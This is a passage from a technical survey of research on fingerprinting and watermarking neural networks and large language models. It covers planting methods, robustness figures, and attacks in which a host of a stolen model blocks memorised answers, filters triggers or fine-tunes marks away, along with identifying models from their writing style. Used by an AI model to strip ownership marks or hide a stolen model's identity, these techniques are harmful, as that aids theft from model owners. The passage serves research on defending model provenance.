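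Earlier schemes could not supply many usable pairs of triggers and answers. Random strings make harmless triggers, but a host can easily recognise and refuse them. Natural questions look ordinary, but training a model to give random, absurd answers to them distorts it, and its benchmark scores drop significantly beyond about 256 pairs.

In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) chose answers that are uncommon but sensible. Their method, Perinucleus sampling, starts with a natural question and ranks the possible next tokens by the unmarked model's probabilities. It skips the most likely tokens, which together make up 80% of the probability, and picks one of the next three at random.

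Suppose the question is about the best season for a visit, and the model gives "spring" 50%, "autumn" 31%, "summer" 9%, "winter" 5% and "now" 1%. The first two make up the 80%, so the method picks from the other three. If it picks "winter", the loss starts at −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. For a random token with a probability of one in a million, the loss would start at about 14, and training would have to change the model much more.

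To protect the model's skill, the program also mixes text written by the original model into the training data and, after each training step, moves the weights three quarters of the way back to their original values. The researchers planted 24,576 pairs in Llama-3.1-8B this way without a significant drop in its score on OpenLLM, a set of standard benchmarks.

The random choice among three tokens also limits false alarms. A model that has never seen the pairs can match the secret answers at most a third of the time on average. For M triggers and k candidate answers, the probability of at least m accidental matches is at most

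exp(−(2/M)(m − M/k)²)

With 100 triggers, three candidates and 60 matches, this is about 7 in 10 million.

### Survival under ordinary changes

The owner can still identify the model even if it loses many of these marks. Nasery and colleagues took a model carrying 8,192 pairs and fine-tuned it on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and replies. The model still gave more than 60% of the secret answers.

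However, the measures that protect skill also make the marks easier to erase. With 1,024 pairs, the model trained with both measures scored 61.1 on OpenLLM and kept 77% of its marks after fine-tuning, while the model trained without them scored 58.0 and kept 97.1%. Gentler training leaves the secret answer only slightly more probable than the alternatives, so a small later change can make another answer the most probable.

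*MEraser* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares three other schemes in Llama 2 7B. Instructional Fingerprinting uses triggers that mix classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens, and they all have the same answer. UTF builds its triggers from tokens that the model rarely saw in training. Chain&Hash uses natural questions as triggers and a cryptographic hash to pick a separate answer for each. The table shows what share of the triggers still worked.

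| Change | Instructional Fingerprinting | UTF | Chain&Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 300 examples | 100% | 75% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples | 100% | 3% | 0% |
| Random pruning of 20% | 50% | 0% | 30% |
| Equal merge with a maths model | 0% | 0% | 80% |

No single change removed all three marks. The merging results also depend on which models are merged. In *ForgetMark*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) merged a marked Mistral 7B in equal parts with its instruction-tuned version and got nearly the opposite result. With one merging method, 87.5% of the Instructional Fingerprinting triggers survived and none of the Chain&Hash triggers did.

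Quantisation does less damage. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt2Fingerprint*, stored 15 marked models at 8-bit precision. In every model, at least 94.3% of the marks still passed their test, compared with at least 96% at full precision.

### Why a harmless mark should be removable

Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, argue that a trigger is both harmless and easy to remove because it involves only inputs that never come up in the task. The mark therefore doesn't reduce accuracy, but a copy trained only on task inputs will learn the skill without the mark.

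They illustrate this with a small network. Its task is to answer 1 when x₁ + x₂ > 1 and 0 otherwise, for inputs between 0 and 1. The owner also wants it to answer 1 whenever x₂ = −1, which never happens in the task. The network answers 1 when this score is positive:

score = ReLU(x₁) + 2·ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(x₂ + 2) + 1

For task inputs, this simplifies to x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is the correct rule. When x₂ is −1, the second term is 0 and the third is −1, so the score is x₁. Because x₁ is positive, the network gives the owner's secret answer.

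A thief now trains a new network on task inputs labelled with the first network's answers. It learns

score = 0.96·ReLU(x₁) + 1.08·ReLU(x₂) − 1

The copy agrees with the correct rule on about 97% of task inputs. But when x₂ is −1, its score is at most −0.04, so it outputs 0 and the mark is gone. The task and the mark had both used the neuron ReLU(x₂ + 2), but sharing it was not enough to preserve the mark.

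The argument is weaker against someone who has stolen the weights. Suppose the thief keeps training the original network on its own scores for task inputs. The error is already zero, so the weights don't change and the mark stays. A new copy trained on the task can easily lack a mark unrelated to that task, but for the same reason ordinary fine-tuning may not remove the mark from the original. This fits the Perinucleus experiments, where random strings with random answers survived fine-tuning better than natural questions with random answers.

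Jia and colleagues also looked at which neurons a mark uses. They trained a network with 32 hidden neurons to read handwritten digits and to give a wrong label to any image with a small white square in the corner. Images with the square activated different neurons than ordinary images did, and fewer of them. A deeper network gave the same result.

If a mark has its own neurons, someone who finds them can delete them with little effect on the task. They are hard to find without the trigger, though, and random pruning removed only some of the marks in the table above. Jia and colleagues responded to the finding by designing entangled marks, which share neurons with the task.

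### Hiding the answers from the owner

A host who runs a stolen model doesn't have to remove the mark to avoid detection if the owner can only query the model. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (September 2025), Nasery and colleagues tested ten schemes against such a host, including Perinucleus, which several of them had helped design. They assumed the host knows how the scheme works but not the secret triggers, and has no other model of the same quality to answer with.

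Their attacks exploit four weaknesses. Most of the trigger schemes check for a memorised answer word for word, so the host can defeat them by blocking the model's most likely words early in a reply. Doing this to every reply lowers quality, but models also tend to give memorised answers unusually high probability, so the host can limit the blocking to answers with such high probability. Some schemes use strings that no ordinary user would type, and a small language model can detect these because they are so improbable. Finally, a text watermark favours the same word combinations in many answers, so a host can learn some of them and make them less likely.

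The table gives the share of trigger questions on which the owner's test failed. The harder tests accept an answer that appears later in the reply or only partly matches, or they use another model. Utility is the average score on the four benchmarks described earlier (IFEval, GSM8K, GPQA-Diamond and TriviaQA).

| Scheme | What the owner looks for | Evasion | Evasion in a harder test | Utility lost |
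|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | fixed reply to an odd message | 100% | 100% | under 5% |
| Chain&Hash | unrelated answers to unusual questions | 100% | 95% | under 6% |
| Perinucleus | uncommon but sensible answers | 100% | 100% | under 5% |
| Implicit Fingerprints | longer, natural-sounding replies | 100% | 100% | under 10% |
| FPEdit | short phrases edited into the weights | 100% | about 90% | about 10% |
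| EditMF | heroes of invented novels | 94% | about 70% | almost none |
| MergePrint, ProFLingo, RoFL | replies to unnatural strings | 100% | not tested | almost none |
| DSWatermark | text watermark on health questions | 65% | not tested | 8% |

Two of the ten schemes, ProFLingo and RoFL, don't plant anything. They search for strings to which the unmodified model already gives unusual answers.

These attacks hide the marks without erasing them, so anyone who ran the same weights without the filter would see the secret answers again. The utility figures come from applying the attacks to unmarked models, so they don't include any damage from planting the marks.

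A host with a high evasion rate can still be identified. With DSWatermark, 35% of the answers to health questions still passed the owner's test at a false-alarm rate of 1%. An innocent model would pass on about one question in a hundred, so an owner who asked a hundred questions would easily tell the two models apart. Nasery and colleagues acknowledge that asking more questions would strengthen the owner's case, but point out that the host might then work out which subject carries the watermark and block it.

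The owner could make the secret answers less noticeable to a host by training them less firmly, but those marks would be the first to disappear in fine-tuning. FPEdit's edits leave the model less confident in its secret answers, and hiding them reduced the model's utility more than hiding most of the other marks did.

Hosts can also work together if the owner has given each of them a copy with different triggers. They put every question to all their copies and refuse to answer when the copies disagree. The Perinucleus paper proposes planting each trigger in a random selection of copies, so that colluding hosts share some triggers. In its tests with 2,048 copies and three colluding hosts, about 500 triggers per copy were enough to identify at least one of the hosts almost every time.

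Their guarantee assumes that when all the colluding copies agree on an answer, the hosts pass it on. The attacks on confident answers break this assumption by blocking an answer even when every copy gives it. Planting more triggers doesn't help if a filter catches all of them.

### Erasing the marks

MEraser changes the weights. The attacker first fine-tunes the model on questions paired with unrelated answers, which breaks the learned connection between trigger and reply. The attacker doesn't need to know the triggers. This training can also damage the model's ordinary answers, so the attacker then fine-tunes it on questions with matching answers.

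Zhang and colleagues used 300 mismatched and 600 matched examples. They tested Instructional Fingerprinting, UTF and Chain&Hash in three models with 7 billion weights each. In all nine cases, the share of working triggers fell from 100% to zero and stayed there after the second round of training. They used four consumer graphics cards, so the method easily meets the requirement that removal take far fewer resources than training a new model.

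How much skill the model lost depended on the mark. The attack on Instructional Fingerprinting, the hardest mark to erase, raised perplexity by 52% for Llama 2, 68% for Mistral and 114% for AmberChat. For the other two marks, the attack lowered perplexity. Zhang and colleagues suggest that planting these marks had overfitted the models and that the later training partly undid this.

Lower perplexity did not always mean better performance, however. Mistral's average across five benchmark scores fell from 50.5% to 45.5% after UTF was removed, and from 48.3% to 46.8% after Chain&Hash was removed. The largest single drop, from 48.1% to 40.3%, came after UTF was removed and was on the first part of ANLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Guessing among the three possible answers would score 33.3%, so the model lost about half of its advantage over chance.

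By the definition of separability used here, MEraser separated the UTF mark from Mistral with a loss of about 5 points on these five scores, and the Chain&Hash mark with a loss of 1.5. The losses could probably be smaller, since the attacker used so few examples to repair the model. Raising the number of matched examples from 600 to 1,000 improved three of the four scores the team remeasured, by less than 2 points each.

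MEraser's tests don't include Perinucleus. Perinucleus answers are closer to what the model would output anyway, so mismatched training might disturb them less. But the measures that protect the model's skill also leave many of these marks close to being forgotten. Without a direct test, it isn't clear which effect would be stronger.

The team also applied the mismatched training once to an unmarked model, saved the resulting weight changes, and added them to marked versions of that model. This erased most of the marks completely, though 37.5% of the UTF triggers still worked.

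### Adding a mark as a weight difference

Owners can copy a mark from one model to others derived from the same original. They subtract the original model's weights from the marked model's weights and add the difference, which contains the mark, to the other models.

Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *WAPITI*, did this with text watermarks that earlier researchers had trained into the weights of Llama 2 and a smaller model, Pythia. Their formula is

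marked fine-tuned model = fine-tuned model + λ × (marked base − unmarked base)

where λ sets the strength of the mark. This avoids training the watermark directly into a specialised model, which had reduced a maths model's score on GSM8K almost to zero. Adding the difference instead left the scores on GSM8K and MMLU nearly unchanged.

The detector could read the mark in the Llama models, but less reliably than when the owner's software adds it while the model is writing. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separating marked text from human text and 0.5 is chance, the detector scored 0.92 for the maths model. With AAR, a watermark of another design, it scored only 0.77. In a chat version of Pythia, it scored 0.61 with both watermarks, little better than chance.

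Chen and colleagues explain the preserved skill by noting that the watermark and fine-tuning change the model's weights in almost perpendicular directions, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.006. This is weak evidence, because most unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular when there are billions of weights. For example, the changes for maths and for question answering had a similarity of only 0.005. The unchanged benchmark scores are better evidence that the mark and the skill can be combined freely.

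If adding the difference between the marked and unmarked base models preserves skill, subtracting it should too. Chen and colleagues say that the owner must keep the difference secret for this reason. An attacker who obtained both versions of the base model could calculate it.

They also argue that the watermark is protected because it is bound to the model's specialised skill. When they trained marked models further on general web text, both the watermark and the skill had declined significantly after 400 steps. But this training can also erode a specialised skill in an unmarked model. An attacker who trained a marked maths model on mathematics might remove the watermark and keep the skill, so the experiment doesn't establish that the two are bound together.

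Prompt2Fingerprint speeds up the process for owners who need a separate trigger for every customer. It trains a second network that reads a description of the trigger and answer and produces the weight difference in one step. In tests with 300 new descriptions for each of 15 models, at least 96% of the marks worked in each model. Most models also kept their marks after fine-tuning. However, a mark counted as working if it made the reply significantly more similar to the intended answer, which is easier than reproducing that answer exactly.

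The effect on skill depended on the benchmark. The average over three tests rose for 13 of the 15 models, mainly because of large gains in reading comprehension, which Chen and colleagues suggest came from ordinary instructions in the training data. That average did not reveal the losses on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science knowledge. Scores there fell for 14 models, by up to 5.5 points, and the average change across all 15 was a loss of 2.4 points.

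### A mark made of forgotten answers

ForgetMark addresses several of the weaknesses described above by dropping the fixed secret answer. Xu and colleagues collected natural questions and kept the 100 that the model answered most confidently. They trained the model to stop giving those answers while also training it on ordinary tasks. To test a suspect model, the owner asks it the same questions and checks whether the original answers are extremely unlikely or are missing from its replies.

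Someone hosting the model has no memorised reply to block, and the questions look much more natural than those of Instructional Fingerprinting or Chain&Hash. The mark also survived merging well. When Mistral and its instruction-tuned version were merged equally, all 100 questions still identified the model, and 89 did when the unmarked version made up 70% of the merge. With another merging method, all 100 did even when that version made up 90%. The comparison leaves out the unmarked version's own score, so it doesn't show how much of this result came from the mark.

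That control matters because an unrelated model that never knew an answer would fail to give it, just like a model trained to forget it. The researchers reduced the risk of confusing the two by choosing answers that the model gave with high confidence, and they set the thresholds so that other models produced almost no false matches. A weaker model, or one trained on different material, might still fail many of the questions.

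In this design the mark is a small loss of capability, so a thief who removes it gets a slightly better model. Ordinary further training tends to remove it too. After 1,000 steps on general conversations, the share of questions that identified the model fell from 100% to between 82% and 87%, depending on the test. After 20,000 steps it was between 18% and 23%. The owner could make the model forget more answers at the start, but the model's own users would also lose those answers. With 100 forgotten answers, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy over 18 tasks fell from 64.0% to 63.1%, and with 200 it fell to 59.3%.

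## Marks built to share features with the task

Several teams have tried to build entangled marks, which are meant to be costly to remove because they share internal features with the task.

### Entangled Watermark Embedding

Jia and colleagues, who built the toy network described earlier, proposed Entangled Watermark Embedding. The model's owner adds a small pattern to images of one class and labels them as a different class. For example, pictures of bags with a white square in the corner might get the label "T-shirt".

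A network trained in the ordinary way learns both kinds of image but keeps the marked ones in a separate cluster of its internal features. To prevent this, Jia and colleagues use the soft nearest neighbour loss, which measures how well two groups are mixed. Here the groups are the marked images and the ordinary images of the target class (real T-shirts). If xᵢ is the list of activations that image i produces in a layer, the loss for that layer is

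SNNL = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln [ Σⱼ exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / T) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / T) ]

where j runs over the other images in the same group as i, and k over all the other images. The fraction is the share of an image's neighbours that belong to its own group, with closer neighbours counting for more. The number T sets how quickly a neighbour's weight falls with distance.

Take two marked and two ordinary images. If the groups are far apart, each image's only close neighbour is in its own group, so the fraction is about 1 and the loss about 0. If all four images are equally far from each other, one of every image's three neighbours is in its group, and the loss is ln 3 ≈ 1.1. A high value therefore means good mixing, and the training objective subtracts it:

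total loss = classification loss − κ × (sum of SNNL over the layers)

A larger factor κ strengthens the mark but risks more accuracy. Training alternates between several batches of ordinary images with κ = 0 and one batch of marked and target-class images with κ above 0. The network sees 1.5 to 2 times as much data as it otherwise would.

Jia and colleagues tested the mark by training a copy of each network on its answers. Their attacker had the original training inputs without the labels, used the marked network to label them, and trained a new network of the same design from scratch. The table compares the entangled mark with an ordinary trigger mark. The rates for marked answers exclude those that an unmarked network would give by accident.

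| Dataset | Owner's accuracy: ordinary mark | Owner's accuracy: entangled mark | Marked answers in the copy: ordinary mark | Marked answers in the copy: entangled mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.0% | 98.9% | 0.3% | 65.7% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 90.5% | 90.3% | 9.0% | 58.1% |
| Speech Commands (spoken words) | 98.1% | 97.5% | 3.6% | 41.7% |
| Fashion MNIST, deeper network | 91.6% | 88.3% | 5.7% | 24.6% |
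| CIFAR-10 | 85.8% | 85.4% | 7.8% | 18.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 54.1% | 53.9% | 8.3% | 21.6% |

On average, copies gave 38.4% of the entangled marked answers and 5.8% of the ordinary marked answers. The owner's network lost an average of 0.81 percentage points of accuracy, mostly because the deeper network lost 3.3 points. Even at the lowest survival rate, the owner could show with 95% confidence that a network was a copy after just under 100 questions.

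The CIFAR-100 comparison is less impressive than it looks because the original network had barely learned the ordinary mark. That network gave only 8.4% of the marked answers, so there was little of the mark for the copy to lose. Papers also differ on how much the entangled mark lowers accuracy. *DeepTracer* reports a drop of 5.17 points on Fashion MNIST in a similarly small network.

### Three claims about removal

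Jia and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't remove the mark without sacrificing the network's usefulness. This conclusion combines three claims: the mark survived the attacks they tried, removing it with those attacks lowers accuracy, and removing it by any method must lower accuracy.

When the researchers pruned stolen copies by deleting the least active neurons, accuracy fell by more than 40 points before the mark dropped below 20%. Fine-tuning after pruning helped the attacker, but about 20% of the marked answers still survived when accuracy began to fall. However, the attacker fine-tuned on labels supplied by the marked network, which can reintroduce the mark. An attacker with correctly labelled images might remove more of it.

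Another attack weakened the mark much more by making κ negative while training the copy, which pushes marked and ordinary images apart. The attacker knew everything about the method except which two classes the owner had chosen. After a correct guess, the mark fell from 48.8% to 6.3% on Fashion MNIST and from 41.6% to 0.1% on MNIST. After a wrong guess, it fell to 22.8% on Fashion MNIST and 30.1% on MNIST. So an attacker who knew the classes could separate the shared features, and the owner's main protection was keeping the classes secret.

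Jia and colleagues argue that with ten classes, training a copy for each of the 90 possible pairs would defeat the purpose of stealing the network. They may be right about the expense, but these figures don't include the copies' accuracy, so they don't show that removing the mark makes a network worse. Testing particular attacks can't establish that every attack must lower accuracy, because someone may later find one that doesn't.

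### Triggers made from training images

A trigger such as a white square in the corner of an image is unrelated to the task, and further training can make a network forget it. In *On Function-Coupled Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) instead made triggers from the training images. One version placed an aeroplane and a cat in opposite corners of a larger white picture and labelled it as a third class. A less conspicuous version blended the two images pixel by pixel. If the first image has a weight of 0.7, a pixel with brightness 200 in the first image and 100 in the second becomes 170.

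They also masked the weights during training, setting a random selection to zero at each step and updating only the rest. A small group of weights then can't hold the mark alone, so the mark spreads through the network.

Wen and colleagues tested four image classifiers. The largest task was Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 categories. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 94.5% without the mark and between 94.2% and 94.6% with it. On Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy rose from 66.0% to nearly 70% with the mark, which they attribute to the masking. That gain makes it hard to tell how much the mark itself lowered accuracy.

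Both kinds of trigger still worked every time after fine-tuning on 1,000 to 2,000 images, after pruning 80% of the weights, and after an attacker planted a second mark by the same method. The second mark worked every time too, so the attacker could also claim ownership. Retraining a CIFAR-10 network on categories from CIFAR-100 lowered the success rate to 82% for the two-corner triggers and 87% for the blended ones.

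Pruning 90% of the weights lowered accuracy by more than 30 points on average, while at least 97% of the marked answers survived. Wen and colleagues take such results as evidence that the mark and the task are coupled, but the network may instead store the mark more redundantly than what it needs for the task. Measuring coupling requires removing the mark and seeing how much accuracy drops, and most of these attacks never removed it.

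The masking also explains some of the results better than the choice of triggers does. On Tiny-ImageNet with 80% of the weights pruned, the two-corner mark with the same triggers fell below 20% without masking but stayed above 90% with it.

Wen and colleagues didn't test whether their marks pass to a copy trained on the network's answers. *DeepTracer* addresses that case with triggers that combine four shrunken training images from different classes. The owner also trains a copy as a thief would and keeps only the triggers that still work in it. This makes the final test more reliable, but part of the method's success comes from selecting the best triggers rather than from a tighter link with the task.

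### A removal attack designed for entangled marks

In *Class-feature Watermark*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) identified a weakness that earlier tests had overlooked. Most of these designs make a marked image by adding a trigger to an ordinary image and giving it a new label, so the network's output has to switch somewhere between the two versions. An attacker who doesn't know the trigger can still disturb the regions around ordinary images where such switches are likely.

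Their attack needs the weights and a small set of ordinary images, 5% of the original training set for CIFAR-10. The attacker takes some of these images, adds strong noise calculated to change the network's answers, and gives the noisy images random labels. The attacker then resets the output layer and fine-tunes the network on the clean and noisy images together, with a penalty that steers the output layer away from its old weights.

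On CIFAR-10, the attack lowered the share of working triggers for Entangled Watermark Embedding from 99.9% to 8.8%, while accuracy fell from 91.98% to 91.44%. Unmarked networks gave the marked answer more often, 17.5% of the time, so the owner could no longer detect the mark. The attack worked equally well on a copy that a thief had trained on the marked network's answers, lowering the share of working triggers from 99.7% to 5.9% and accuracy from 89.2% to 88.5%. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten categories, removing the mark lowered accuracy by about 2 points.

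Under the definition of separability, the mark in the CIFAR-10 network was separable with a loss of 0.54 points of accuracy, whereas the estimate from pruning was more than 40 points. Each attack gives only an upper limit on the loss needed to remove a mark, so separability should be judged by the successful attack with the smallest loss. Xiao and colleagues say that earlier methods fail against entangled marks, but in the same comparison an older attack that tries to reconstruct the trigger reduced the mark to 12.7% with a loss of 1.8 points.

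A real attacker would struggle to choose the noise strength, because they can't check whether the mark is gone. With weak noise, 31 to 91% of the marked answers survived, depending on another setting. Strong noise left at most 4% but lowered performance by 2.5 to 3.8 points. A cautious attacker might therefore accept a larger loss than the one in the best result.

### Class-feature watermarks

Xiao and colleagues also propose a measure of entanglement. For each layer, they average the activations over the marked inputs and over the ordinary inputs, then take the cosine similarity of the two averages, ignoring its sign. The entanglement is the lowest value across the layers, so similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.2. They use the lowest value because they expect one layer with unrelated features to be enough to keep a copy from learning the mark. Across several designs, copies lost most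 of the mark once entanglement fell below about 0.3. They also prove a link between high entanglement and resistance to known kinds of removal, but their own attack shows that a new kind can overcome that resistance.

Their replacement, the class-feature watermark, doesn't use modified task images. For CIFAR-10, they took 150 images from ten categories that CIFAR-10 doesn't contain and gave them all one label. No ordinary image has a marked version, so there is no boundary between the two for the attacker to disturb. Further training raises the entanglement and keeps the marked images close together in the network's features.

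After an attack, the model tends to give many of the marked images the same other label, which the owner can predict. The owner's test therefore counts answers that match either label. The table gives the weaker result from two copying methods, before and after the removal attack.

| Dataset | Accuracy: unmarked → marked | Test score, unmarked network | Test score, copy | Test score, copy after removal |
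|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.6% → 93.3% | 12.0% | 88.0% | 74.7% |
| CIFAR-20 (CIFAR-100 in 20 groups) | 81.6% → 81.3% | 6.7% | 81.3% | 64.7% |
| Imagenette | 88.1% → 85.4% | 11.4% | 83.3% | 73.3% |
| DBPedia (text by topic) | 98.2% → 98.0% | 15.4% | 94.3% | 80.6% |
| Speech Commands | 97.4% → 97.0% | 8.7% | 94.0% | 79.4% |

The removal attack changed the copies' accuracy by less than 2 points in either direction, but it did not remove the mark. On CIFAR-10, the mark also survived nine other removal methods. But none of these attacks was designed for a mark made of foreign images. An attacker who knew the design could train the network on many kinds of foreign images with scattered labels, which might break up the marked group.

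Entanglement doesn't fully explain why the mark survives copying either. When the team trained the network only to keep the marked images together, its entanglement was 0.04, yet copies gave the planted label for 69% of the marked images. With no special training, entanglement was higher, at 0.19, but copies gave the planted label for only 57%. The complete method had an entanglement of 0.75, and its copies gave the planted label for 91%.

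A mark can also be hard to remove because it is hard to find. Attackers often search for inputs close enough to the trigger to produce the marked answer, then train the network to forget that answer. To counter this, *SEW* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains the network to give the planted label for the exact trigger and the true labels for slightly distorted triggers. Qiu and colleagues report that the mark withstood six removal attacks. Their method makes the mark more specific rather than making it share more features with the task. Citing earlier evaluations, they also say that no existing trigger mark withstands every attack.

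### Marks that survive by damaging the task

Some marks may survive copying because they damage the model's performance on the task. Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Reliable Model Watermarking* with a deliberately crude mark. After every ordinary batch, they trained the network on unmodified images of one class labelled as another. In the extreme case, copies of the CIFAR-100 network kept nearly all the marked answers. Overall accuracy fell by only about 1 point because the network had stopped recognising just one of its hundred classes.

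Zhu and colleagues found a milder form of the same problem in two published designs. The first, MEA-Defender, builds triggers from images of two classes, and the second trains the network to hold its marked answers by a wide margin. Both networks mislabelled some of their own training images, which the attacker then used to train the copy. These errors on ordinary images accounted for much of the apparent coupling. When the mislabelled images were left out, the share of marked answers in the copies fell from 87.8% to 30.4% for MEA-Defender and from 78.6% to 53.4% for the second design.

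Marked networks were also easier to fool. The team looked for one fixed pattern of at most 200 changed pixels, less than 0.5% of an Imagenette photograph, that would cause as many errors as possible. Such patterns fooled an unmarked network on 2.4% of images and a network marked with Entangled Watermark Embedding on 83.2%. Marking reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs only from 98.3% to 95.9%. Removing the mark might therefore make a stolen network harder to fool, though the experiment didn't test this.

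In these tests, copies kept 40.8% of the marked answers from Entangled Watermark Embedding on CIFAR-10. Jia and colleagues measured 18.7%, Wen and colleagues measured 75.4%, and Xiao and colleagues measured over 99%. The teams used different networks, triggers and copying data, so a survival rate measured in one set-up poorly predicts the rate in another.

Zhu and colleagues propose using correct answers as the mark. They use an image generator to produce recognisable pictures that ordinary networks misclassify, then train the owner's network to classify them correctly. The score is the network's accuracy on these pictures minus its accuracy on a control set of similar pictures that the owner's network gets wrong. Copies scored 88% on CIFAR-10, 83% on CIFAR-100 and 68% on Imagenette. The marked network's accuracy on Imagenette was 98.0%, close to the unmarked network's 98.3%. The 200-pixel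 patterns fooled the marked network only 2.5% of the time.

This mark is a small extra skill, so removing it should make the network slightly worse. But a network that improved at difficult images in general would also get the control set right, which would lower the owner's score. The team tried one relevant attack, fine-tuning on deliberately distorted images. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the owner's score from 100% to 55.7%, but accuracy also fell from 94.0% to 88.9%.

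### A controlled test of shared features

Most of this evidence comes from small image classifiers, and none comes from language models that write text. The designs also differ in many ways besides how many features the mark shares with the task, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of sharing. A study of unlearning, the deliberate removal of knowledge from a trained model, comes closer.

In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six language models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia. They reserved a small part of each model for biology. In one training mode, biology articles changed only the reserved part, and the researchers switched that part off for some of the other articles. They trained one model without this mode, one with it throughout, and the other four with it for the last 20, 40,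 60 or 80% of training. The longer a model trained in this mode, the more its internal features for biology differed from those for other subjects.

The researchers then removed the biology knowledge from each model with three standard methods and compared the damage to other subjects at the same level of forgetting. With two of the methods, the most disentangled models had about a quarter as much damage as the most entangled one. With the third, the most entangled model had 1.3 times as much damage as the most disentangled ones, and the margins of error overlapped. The data and the removal methods were the same for every model, so this is good evidence that removing knowledge does more damage to other subjects when they share features with it. Wybitul and colleagues caution that the special training may have changed other properties of the models too.

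The most entangled of the six models was the one with ordinary training. The experiment therefore shows that less sharing than usual makes removal less damaging, but not whether an owner can make removal more damaging by forcing extra sharing. The removal method also mattered more than the degree of sharing, since the gentlest method did roughly a hundredth as much damage as the harshest. A thief's task is harder in one respect, because the researchers could train directly against the biology articles, while a thief doesn't have the owner's triggers.

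## Recognising a model from the text it writes

A planted mark helps only an owner who added it before the theft. A model's ordinary answers can also identify it without any preparation by the owner, because each model writes in a recognisable way. Several studies have measured how much rewriting this fingerprint survives, but few of them checked whether the rewritten answers were as good as the originals.

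### How a classifier identifies the source

To build a classifier, the examiner sends the same questions to every candidate model and labels each answer with the model that wrote it. The simplest classifiers then count words. Suppose "certainly" appears in 40% of model A's answers and 5% of model B's, while "according to" appears in 5% of A's and 25% of B's. An answer that contains "certainly" but not "according to" favours A by a factor of

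(0.40 / 0.05) × (0.95 / 0.75) ≈ 10

if the two phrases occur independently. If both models were equally likely at the start, the probability that A wrote the answer is now about 91%. Real classifiers combine thousands of such clues, so they can identify an answer in which no single phrase gives the model away.

McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024) showed in *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* that short sequences of words, letters and parts of speech were enough to distinguish ChatGPT, the smaller model Flan T5 and human writers, with an average F1 score of 0.94. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) used a stronger classifier in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, a language model fine-tuned to identify the source of a text. They collected 11,000 answers from each of five chat models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3), trained the classifier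 on 10,000 from each model and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

Related models are harder to tell apart. Accuracy in distinguishing four sizes of Qwen2.5 was 59.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. Models that differ only in their random seed write almost alike.

The strongest current models can recognise other models' writing without being trained to. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 single texts and no list of candidates. It named the right developer for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for only 35.1% of texts from eight other developers' models. Naming the exact model was harder. Claude Fable 5.2 did this for 64% of texts from three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of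 1,792 texts from models released in 2026.

### Word choice, layout and meaning

Sun and colleagues looked for the signal by removing one kind of information at a time and training a new classifier on what was left. Without punctuation and formatting, accuracy on the five chat models was still 95.1%. Shuffling the remaining words lowered it only to 88.9%, so word order matters little. Shuffling the letters lowered it to 39.1%. Most of the signal therefore comes from which words a model uses and how often, including very common ones. Claude, for example, used "the", "and" and "of" less than the other four models.

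Layout also reveals a good deal about which model wrote a text. When the researchers replaced all the words with a placeholder and kept only formatting such as headings, lists and bold type, the classifier was right 73.1% of the time. But the clues overlap, so removing one kind leaves most of the signal. In a test with four smaller models, telling them to write without formatting lowered accuracy only from 96.3% to 91.4%.

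Sun and colleagues then had another model, GPT-4o mini, rewrite the chat models' answers. Accuracy was 91.4% when it paraphrased them, 91.8% when it translated them into Chinese and 58.1% when it summarised them in one paragraph. They conclude that the models also differ in what their answers mean. The summaries are the best evidence for this, because they discard most of the original wording and layout.

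These figures are for classifiers that the researchers retrained on the rewritten text. To train such a classifier, an examiner would have to know how a thief rewrites answers, and a classifier trained on ordinary answers might do much worse.

### What remains after each step

In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) removed clues to each model's identity in stages. They collected answers to 799 prompts from eight models, each from a different family, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The first three changes in the table are cumulative. The paraphrases are of the original answers, and the last two rows apply all three removals to the paraphrased text.

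| Version of the answers | All clues | Word and letter sequences only | Length, layout, punctuation and repetition only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.4% | 80.1% | 52.4% |
| Opening and closing words cut | 76.1% | 76.3% | 48.8% |
| Formatting also removed | 71.9% | 72.5% | 41.9% |
| Capitals, punctuation and symbols also removed | 67.0% | 67.8% | 25.6% |
| About a third of sentences paraphrased | 77.9% | 74.4% | 50.9% |
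| Whole answer paraphrased | 71.9% | 68.2% | 48.1% |
| A third paraphrased, then all removals | 61.5% | 61.0% | 24.5% |
| Whole answer paraphrased, then all removals | 55.9% | 53.9% | 23.1% |

Even the harshest treatment left accuracy at more than four times chance, so it would hardly protect a thief who answers many questions. If a classifier is right 56% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other seven models, the model it picks most often across twenty answers will almost always be the correct one.

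However, the paraphrases were fairly conservative, because the paraphrasing model was instructed to preserve tone, formality, list structure and approximate length. The features that survived are therefore a mixture of content and style, and a thief could change the style by asking for a different tone.

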